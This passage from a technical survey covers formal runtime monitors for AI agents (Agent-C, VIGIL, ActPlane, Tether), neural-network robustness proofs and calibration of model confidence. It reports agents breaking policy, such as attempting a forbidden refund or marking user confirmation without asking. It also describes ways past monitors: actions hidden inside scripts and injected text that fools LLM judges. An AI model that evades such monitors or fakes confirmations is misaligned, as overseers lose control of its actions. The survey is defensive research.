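When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace *τ* and the rules *Ψ* into logic. The solver Z3 then checks whether

*τ* and *Ψ*

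can both be true for some continuation of the run. If no continuation works, the call would break a rule beyond repair, so Agent-C discards it. This is the test for a good prefix that Ray's theorem on gates requires. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver runs out of time, so it *fails closed*.

The model then tries again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can step back to the start of the faulty call and have the model continue differently. Commercial models don't allow this, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B, stepping back worked better than resending the prompt. The model completed 42% of retail tasks instead of 37%, and wrote 40% fewer words and symbols.

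Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. "Compliant" is the share of runs that followed the encoded policy, and "successful" is the share that also completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Compliant without Agent-C | Compliant with it | Successful without it | Successful with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
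| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

On the airline tasks, Agent-C cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate from 30% to zero but raised its success rate by only 1.5 points, so most of the runs it kept within policy still failed. With Qwen3-32B on the same tasks, AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C, at 38.7%, but a fifth of its runs broke the policy.

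Agent-C helped more against dishonest users. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though the policy in its instructions prohibited it. Agent-C blocked the call, and the agent passed the case to a person. On 17 adversarial retail tasks, the model took the harmful action 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

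*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. Its main example comes from software for self-driving cars. One skill estimates how the camera moved, and another uses that estimate to find moving objects. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before the second skill runs. In a recorded run, the agent validated only the final output. Every call looked normal, and the final output passed its format checks, even though it depended on an unvalidated estimate.

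VIGIL's rule for this case uses a variable, so that an agent may use *x* only after validating that same *x*. The approval rule ties an approval to its invoice in the same way. When the solver finds a conflict between the rule and the trace, it also returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the step VIGIL should block.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs with published skills, including one caused by a defect in NVIDIA's skills that the maintainer acknowledged. The runs with published skills used dummy programs instead of the outside tools, and these only logged each call, so the results show how well VIGIL detects violations but not whether agents recover and finish their work.

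### Actions hidden inside scripts

If the invoice assistant writes a script and runs it, a trace of tool calls may show only `python report.py`. The script could email the supplier database to a stranger, and neither Agent-C nor VIGIL would detect the email.

ActPlane enforces rules inside the operating system's kernel, which handles file access, new programs and network connections, whether they come from a tool call or a script. It attaches labels to files, programs and network addresses. A program that reads a secret file receives the file's label, and so does any file the program writes afterwards. A rule can then forbid any program with that label from connecting to the internet. ActPlane also tracks the order of events, so it can stop an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

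To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and had a model generate 190 traces, some of which hid the forbidden action in a file that looked harmless. Three monitors that check tool calls got almost none of the hidden cases right. Over all the traces, ActPlane led to the correct outcome in 76% of cases, and the best of the three monitors did so in 49%.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking a password. For each task, a model read the description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented the unsafe action in 78 of them, or 74%. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, the contents of a file, or a change inside an outside service such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had done safely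 without it.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to that of a Linux kernel build, which uses the operating system much more heavily. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule was broken in these tests, so these figures don't include the time an agent would spend on retries. On 21 coding tasks chosen because they contained rules that ActPlane could enforce, the agent's score for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points.

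*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries out each command before letting it take effect. The system runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds its outgoing network traffic. If the rules allow everything the command did, the system keeps the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

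Suppose the company's bank balance is in a file labelled "Sensitive", and the invoice assistant runs three commands:

1. It uploads `reply.txt` to a supplier's website. The file is public, so Tether allows this.
2. It copies the balance into `reply.txt`. Tether allows this too, but the file's label changes to "Sensitive".
3. It uploads `reply.txt` again. Tether blocks this, although the command is the same as the first one.

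Tether stores a label *σ*(*f*) for each file *f* and a label *T* for everything the agent has read. When the agent reads a file, *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *σ*(*f*), the stricter of the two labels. The agent may upload *f* only if *T* ⊔ *σ*(*f*) is "Public". Copying a file doesn't change *T*, because the file's contents never reach the model, so the agent can back up the balance and still upload other files.

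Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared it with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

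These figures overstate Tether's performance because they cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and because the team had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. Tracing also slowed the experiments significantly, though faster tracing tools exist.

### Labels as a substitute for comparing runs

A gate observes only one run, so it can't directly check noninterference, for example whether an email to a supplier would be different if the bank balance were different. Labels let it check instead whether data from the balance could have reached the email, which requires only one run.

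The substitute is conservative because data that could have reached the email often didn't. Working out exactly which data a program used is impossible in general, so Tether treats whatever a script writes as something that may depend on everything the script has read. If a script reads the balance and then writes "Thank you for your invoice" to a file, the file gets the "Sensitive" label even though that text doesn't use the balance.

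This blocks some useful work. In 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had run a command such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a folder. The search opened secret files too, so Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked its later actions. Similarly, if the invoice assistant reads the balance to check that the company can cover a payment, it may be unable to email any supplier for the rest of the session. ActPlane has the same problem because its labels accumulate. Its developers suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear them.

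Labels can also miss a leak. Suppose a script reads the balance and creates an empty file only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, there is no file to carry a label, but another program can still detect that the balance is high by checking for the file. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't precisely guarantee noninterference for this kind of reason.

### What Lean proves about Tether

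Tether's rules are written in Lean, and Lean has checked proofs of seven guarantees about the policy used in the tests. Two of these are that "Secret" data never enters the agent's context and that no data reaches a blocked website. All seven hold for any sequence of actions, however long. A language model helped write the proofs. Lean has also checked some facts about the rule language, such as that adding a permissive rule can never override a ban.

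The proofs cover abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A separate program translates what a command did into these actions, and nobody has proved that program correct. If it misses a copy, the file keeps its old label and the proven policy allows the upload. To look for such gaps, the team generated random sequences of file operations and had a model attack the system on ten small tasks. The attacks initially succeeded 40% of the time. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, no attack succeeded, but ten tasks can't rule out remaining gaps.

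### What 100% conformance means

Agent-C's 100% compliance means that no run broke the encoded rules, judged by the data available to Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call that Agent-C allows is added to it. The proof assumes that the records are correct and that no other process changes them during the check. If the database lists the wrong owner for an order, Agent-C will show the order to the wrong person, and the run will still count as compliant.

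Some of the facts come from the agent itself. Several airline and retail rules require the user's explicit confirmation, so the team gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records in the trace that the user said yes. If the agent calls this tool without asking the user, the check still passes. A company could avoid this by having the user confirm with a button that the agent can't press, which would make the confirmation an attested field.

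In other systems, a language model supplies the facts. *QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that an agent must not publish sensitive information. The logic is exact, but a model decides whether text is sensitive, so the rule lets through any password that the model fails to recognise. The system re-examines every fact that a rule about the proposed action needs, so it doesn't skip a relevant fact, but the model can still get the fact wrong.

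Facts can also be missing from the record. Like Datalog, VIGIL treats any missing fact as false, so a gap in the log can block a legitimate payment or allow a forbidden one. Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the log of tool calls is complete.

ActPlane's 74% may be as impressive as Agent-C's 100%, because an independent program scored the workplace tasks by checking the final result for harm. A harmful action therefore counted against ActPlane even when no rule covered it.

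### Uncovered actions and lost work

Even a monitor in the operating system can miss actions. A rule that names the program `git` doesn't apply to another program that does the same job, although ActPlane still detects the files that program writes and the connections it makes. Tether can't follow processes that continue in the background after a command ends, or track data through a database. Its developers handle this by blocking what it can't trace, which keeps the guarantee but makes the agent less useful.

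Blocking doesn't help when the harm is in the content. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert a malicious line, and the operating system handles this like any other edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require a model to read the content, so a formal monitor alone could not handle them.

Enforcement can also reduce task success. In one airline task, the agent failed all five runs, repeatedly proposing calls that the gate rejected. Reddy and colleagues say that a gate guarantees only that the forbidden call doesn't go through, and that recovery depends on the model. They also tried gates on retail tasks, where gates could add little because the tools already enforce most of the rules. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted,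 though the difference is small enough to be chance.

Sistla and colleagues defend most of Tether's false alarms as correct refusals. In 57 of the 74, the agent had changed a protected file or contacted a website without being asked to. Their defence is only partly convincing, because some of the file changes came from installing software, which can be a normal step in a coding task. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases instead of refusing.

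Someone would then have to answer the questions. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% means that Tether interrupts about 47 harmless runs for every attack it stops. A person who has already approved dozens of harmless runs may not look closely at the next one.

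## Robustness: checking behaviour across many inputs

A gate checks one run at a time. Robustness is a claim about many runs: the system gives the same output for every input in a stated neighbourhood of *x*. In symbols,

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*,

where *d* measures the distance between two inputs and *ε* is the size of the neighbourhood. For an image classifier, the neighbourhood might contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

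A single failure disproves the claim that an assistant behaves correctly on every input in a set, but passing tests on a sample of those inputs doesn't prove it. Suppose an invoice contains 20 words that could each be written in three ways, which gives about 3.5 billion versions. Even if the assistant handles 300 randomly chosen versions correctly, its failure rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, a fraudster could use any of about 35 million versions that the assistant mishandles.

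A proof has to cover all the versions at once. This is possible for some neural networks.

### Bounds for a tiny network

Many neural networks are built from units that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Take a network that accepts an invoice if its score *y* is above 0. Its only input, *x*, is how much brighter or darker the scan is than normal, from −1 to 1:

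*a* = ReLU(*x*)
*b* = ReLU(−*x*)
*y* = 1.5 − *a* − *b*

For a normal scan, *x* is 0 and the score is 1.5, so the network accepts the invoice. To prove that it does so at every brightness, we can calculate the network's output for the whole range of *x* at once. If *x* is between −1 and 1, so is −*x*, and *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1. The score is therefore between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5.

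The lower bound is below 0, so this proof attempt fails, even though the network accepts the invoice at every brightness. The true minimum is 0.5, because only one of *a* and *b* can be positive at a time. The bound is loose because the method treats *a* and *b* as independent, although both depend on *x*.

These bounds are sound because the computed set contains every output the network can produce, so if the whole set is acceptable, the network is too (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026). They are incomplete because the set may also contain outputs the network never produces.

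### Splitting into cases

We can tighten the bounds by splitting the range at 0. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, each unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so *n* such units can produce up to 2^*n* cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of equally hard problems with no known method that is always fast.

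One member of this family is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*". A ReLU unit can test such a condition: if 1 means true and 0 means false, ReLU(*C* − *A* − *B*) is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. ReLU networks can therefore encode 3-SAT puzzles, and a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every such puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles. Four of the competing tools solved all 100, so not every instance is as hard as the worst case.

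Good verifiers avoid many splits by using better bounds. Instead of a plain range for each unit, they use straight lines that depend on the input. For *x* between −1 and 1,

ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2.

When we add these, *x* cancels out, so *a* + *b* is at most 1 and the score is at least 0.5. This proves the claim without a split. In larger networks the lines also leave gaps, and the verifier has to split the cases where those gaps matter.

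### How large a network can be

Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. It proved the claim in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182, which left 209 unsolved. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Changes allowed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
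| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges for five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | From a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to check. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but the winner solved a smaller share of their problems. One reason is that some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change. Another is that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines give poor bounds on these products.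 The transformer problems were also harder because their developers had removed the easy ones.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One set of problems uses classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. One classifier trained for pixel changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it also labelled every nearby image correctly in 66.0% of cases. For changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

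Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof is harder to detect because the competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that another program can check, as Lean does. Ladner and colleagues hope to require this eventually. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer problems, but the developers had filtered out problems with known counterexamples, so this set was unlikely to expose a false proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

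### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to every pixel of an image, asks the classifier for a label, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most common label. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *pB* the same for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the final answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

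*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 in one pixel or of 0.01 in each of 4,096 pixels.

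The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so a small change to the image can't change the vote by much. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and the image moves straight towards it. If 90% of the noisy copies are on one side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, so the vote is tied after the image has moved 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

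The certificate is statistical because *pA* and *pB* can only be estimated. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives the formula with a lower confidence bound for *pA* and an upper one for *pB*. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that *pA* is at least about 0.89, which reduces *R* to about 0.61. If only 100 copies are tested and 90 agree, *R* falls below 0.4.

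If the bounds on *pA* and *pB* are correct, the guarantee holds for every image within the radius, including any that an attacker might choose. But at 99.9% confidence, there is up to a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample produced a wrong bound.

The certificate covers the majority vote, not the original classifier, so a company has to use the vote in operation too. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), a certificate requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models. If each call to the invoice assistant cost one cent, 100,000 samples would cost $1,000 per invoice.

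### Sentences with the same meaning

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that language models work with a fixed vocabulary, so adding bell-curve noise to a word is not well defined. Some methods randomly hide or replace words instead. *CluCERT* (2025) first filters the input so that the guarantee applies to its core meaning.

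Defining the neighbourhood is the deeper problem. "Pay invoice 118" and "Pay invoice 119" differ by only one word, but the assistant should treat them differently. "Please settle the bill from Acme" and "Acme's invoice is due, so send them the money" share few words, but it should probably treat them alike. Researchers have tried several substitutes for "same meaning", and some use *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text.

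| Neighbourhood | What it wrongly includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a few changed words | "Pay invoice 119" | Paraphrases that change most words |
| A small region around a sentence's embedding | Points that match no sentence | Most or all other sentences |
| A box around the embeddings of known paraphrases | Points that match no sentence | Paraphrases outside the box |
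| All combinations of listed synonyms | Synonyms that don't fit the context | Changes in sentence structure |

The verification competition includes a test of the box method on small classifiers that decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The developers generated paraphrases of each sentence, reduced each paraphrase to 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 662. A refutation may be harmless, because the point it identifies may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs don't cover new paraphrases that fall outside the box.

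In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the second method to the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 samples, they certified that small changes to the embeddings would not alter the model's next token (a word or part of a word). The number rose to 45 when they compared only the 20 most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

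However, the certified region reached only 3–7% of the way to the nearest sentence with a different token, so it apparently contained no sentence except the original. The result is also weaker than a full proof because the bounds rest partly on a sampled estimate, which the team doubled for safety. A search for counterexamples found none.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a neighbourhood from synonyms. For each word, they include the embeddings of its synonyms and all the points between them, which covers every combination of synonyms without listing each one. Existing verifiers can't yet handle this set for a whole language model, so they checked individual layers. In ordinary tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. These changes aren't all errors, because a synonym can change the meaning,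 as when "beak" replaces "bill" in a sentence about an invoice.

### Agents under rewording

Researchers have no agreed definition of which inputs count as close to a given one, so most research on agents tests samples of rewordings. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate on paraphrased tasks by its rate on the originals, and cap the ratio at 1. They tested 15 models with five paraphrases of each task. Most models handled faulty tools and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

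This ratio can hide inconsistency. Suppose the invoice assistant gets 8 of 10 invoices right. After rewording, it gets the other two right but fails on two that it previously got right. The ratio is 1, although rewording changed the result for four invoices.

Zhang and Guo (2026) avoid this in *AgentDiff* by comparing the agent's answer to each variant of a question with its answer to the original. They tested ten models on about 11,150 variants of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes in presentation, such as a new layout or an added irrelevant sentence. In a follow-up with another model, the agent's first action usually stayed the same after a paraphrase, but its reasoning began to drift at the second step, which a test of only the first action would miss.

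The size of the gap is uncertain. It fell to 11.1 points when the Qwen models were excluded, so those models account for much of it. A small Qwen model also checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. If it approved paraphrases that changed the meaning, the agents were right to change their answers to them.

A better judge wouldn't fully solve this problem, because rewordings preserve meaning to different degrees. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of rewordings from 1 to 5. A 3 means the intent is the same but a detail has become ambiguous. If "Pay Acme on 3 May" becomes "Pay Acme in early May", an agent that pays on a different day has arguably done nothing wrong. An agent will look more robust if the tester excludes such cases.

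Agents' behaviour also varies when the wording stays the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated identical requests and found that 60% of the differences in behaviour began in the first two steps. Ambiguous tasks reduced by 28% the consistency of the details that agents passed to tools. A robustness test therefore needs to measure how much behaviour varies across identical requests. If the invoice assistant changes its decision on 5% of identical copies and 8% of reworded ones, rewording accounts for only about 3 percentage points. Random variation distorts the comparison in *AgentDiff* less because it affects both kinds of change.

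### When someone can change what the judge sees

Results on ordinary rewordings don't reliably predict what happens when someone is trying to cause a mistake. Ray shows how this affects a judge that screens an agent's actions, for example by deciding whether an email contains personal data. The company collects examples of real violations and sets the judge's threshold so that it misses at most *δ*/*H* of them, where *H* is the number of actions in a run. If future violations resemble the examples, the chance that a run contains a missed violation is at most *δ* on average. To keep that chance to at most 5% over ten actions, the judge may miss at most 0.5% of violations.

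Now suppose an outsider can add a limited amount of text to what the judge reads, without changing the action itself. Let *η* be the largest increase in the miss rate that any such addition can cause, at any threshold. Ray calls this the robustness margin and proves that the limit on the risk rises from *δ* to

*δ* + *Hη*.

If *η* is 2%, the limit in the example rises from 5% to 25%. If *η* is 10%, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

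The company can restore the original guarantee by calibrating the judge to a stricter target, *δ*/*H* − *η*, but the judge will then block more legitimate actions. This works only if the company has verified that *η* is below *δ*/*H* (0.5% here). In Ray's experiment, adding one fixed 16-token text raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at the one threshold tested.

More experiments of this kind can only give a lower bound on the margin, but the company needs an upper bound that holds whatever text an outsider adds. That would require a robustness proof for the judge, and current proofs for language models cover only tiny input changes on small models. It is more practical to keep untrusted text away from the judge with information-flow limits, or to avoid using a judge where a rule doesn't need one. The gate for the approval rule never reads the invoice's text,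 so the wording can't change its verdict on a payment.

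## Calibration: checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A single example can't show whether an agent is calibrated, because calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with how often it is right over many predictions. An auditor has to collect predictions, find out which were right, and allow for chance. By contrast, two copies of one invoice that get different decisions are enough to show that an assistant isn't robust.

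### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Let *c* be the confidence that an agent states, and let *Y* be 1 if the agent turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. The agent is calibrated if

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every level of confidence *p* that it uses. For example, it must be right in 90% of the cases where it says 90%.

Suppose the invoice assistant says it is 90% sure that each of 100 invoices is genuine, and 80 of them are. The gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Another 100 invoices would give a slightly different result, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

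√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

The true gap is therefore probably between 0.02 and 0.18. If the assistant had got 16 of only 20 predictions right, the gap would again be 0.10, but the standard error would be about 0.09. A perfectly calibrated assistant would do at least that badly about 13% of the time on 20 invoices, compared with 0.2% on 100, so the smaller sample is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

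A single mistake is even weaker evidence of miscalibration, unless the agent stated 100% confidence. One mistake at that level shows that the agent is not calibrated there.

Agents use many levels of confidence, so auditors usually sort predictions into bins, such as 80–89% and 90–100%. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

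ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |mean confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

In an extreme example from August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and the model tried to settle the other 87.

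| Stated chance | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 0.900 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.513. The stated chances imply about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. The list left out everything the model rated below 50%, so the result doesn't show whether its low estimates are also too high.

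The estimates were still useful for deciding what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The *AUROC*, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a random success received a higher confidence than a random failure. The model scored 0.714, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An agent can also be calibrated but useless. If 95% of invoices are genuine and the assistant says "95%" for every one, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the forgeries. The *Brier score*, the average of (*c* − *Y*)², reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, and a score of zero is perfect. An agent gets the best expected score by stating what it believes, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a reward with this property to train an agent's confidence. On the conjectures,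 ChatGPT scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

### Current models and agents

Models are less overconfident on more ordinary tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave agents built on six frontier models 41 questions about financial documents, with three runs of each. In one condition the agents had only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find those documents among many others. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

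| Model and documents | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, all | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer in the first condition a confidence of at least 90%, so its confidence was little help in finding its mistakes. Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of the scale, but when it gave a confidence in the 80s, it was right only 65% of the time in both conditions.

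Three runs of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than three separate questions. But even if the 123 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol count as only 41, the standard error is about 0.06, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.16. Chance could easily explain Fable 5's gap of 0.05 with all the documents.

The grader also introduced errors by sometimes rejecting a right answer because of its form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". This makes models look more overconfident than they are. When the agents had all the documents, 72% of the six models' answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80% or more. Sánchez found that this share fell to about 50% after a provisional regrading.

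Some models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 slightly older models on 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions had answers the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Opus was underconfident in all four categories of question. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

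Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. These scores partly measure knowledge, since a perfectly calibrated model that is always 90% sure scores 0.09 and one that is always 50% sure scores 0.25. But the expected score of a perfectly calibrated model is never worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite must be badly miscalibrated. Since some models are overconfident and others underconfident, a company can't apply the same correction to every model, such as subtracting 15 points from its stated confidence.

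### How many labels an audit needs

A *label* records whether a prediction was right. Measuring the ECE takes more labels than measuring one gap, because errors can cancel within a wide bin and each narrower bin needs its own labels. Suppose the assistant is right on 95 of the 100 invoices where it says 85%, and on 85 of the 100 where it says 95%. If the two groups are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. If they share a bin from 80% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is 0.

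Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer predictions, and chance then inflates the ECE because the ECE treats every gap as positive. If a perfectly calibrated assistant makes 20 predictions at 90%, the gap between its stated confidence and its measured accuracy will average about 0.05.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that no finite sample is enough to estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) without further assumptions. For example, an assistant might always be right when it states 90.1% confidence and always wrong when it states 90.2%, and an auditor who has seen each number at most once can't rule this out.

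Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, assumes that the gap changes smoothly. If the stated confidence changes by some amount, the gap changes by at most *L* times that amount. With *L* = 1, the gaps at 90% and 92% can differ by at most 0.02. Let *ε* be the model's error rate, *m* the number of labels and *B* the number of bins. Two errors then compete:

- Treating all predictions in a bin alike causes an error of up to *L*/*B*.
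- Chance causes an error of about √(*εB*/*m*).

More bins reduce the first error and increase the second. The best compromise is about (*L*²*m*/*ε*)^(1/3) bins, which gives a total error of about

(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3).

An auditor needs eight times as many labels to halve this error, but only four times as many to halve the error of a simple average. Wang proves that no method based on a random sample can improve on the eightfold rate by more than a logarithmic factor if the model's confidences cluster around its true accuracy.

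Detecting a gap takes far fewer labels than measuring it. Detecting a gap as large as the error rate takes on the order of 1/*ε* labels, while estimating the ECE to within *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*² when *L* = 1.

| Error rate | Labels to detect a gap of size *ε* | Labels to estimate the ECE to within *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

These formulas leave out constant factors, so an auditor shouldn't use them to plan a sample. If an assistant says 95% but is right only 90% of the time, it will make two mistakes in 20 predictions on average, compared with one for a calibrated assistant. That difference is too small to detect reliably. A conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about 150 labelled predictions. If the assistant says 99% and is right 98% of the time, the test needs about 800.

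Wang's conclusion that better models are harder to audit is true only relative to the error rate. With 10,000 labels and *L* = 1, the formula gives an estimation error of 0.017 when the model is wrong 5% of the time and 0.010 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The estimate for the better model is more precise, but its uncertainty is as large as the error rate. This matters if the company wants to know whether it pays 1% or 2% of forged invoices, because paying 2% doubles the loss.

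Often the company has a simpler question, such as whether invoices marked 95% are genuine 95% of the time. The ordinary standard error is enough to answer that, and *L* isn't needed.

### Choosing which cases to label

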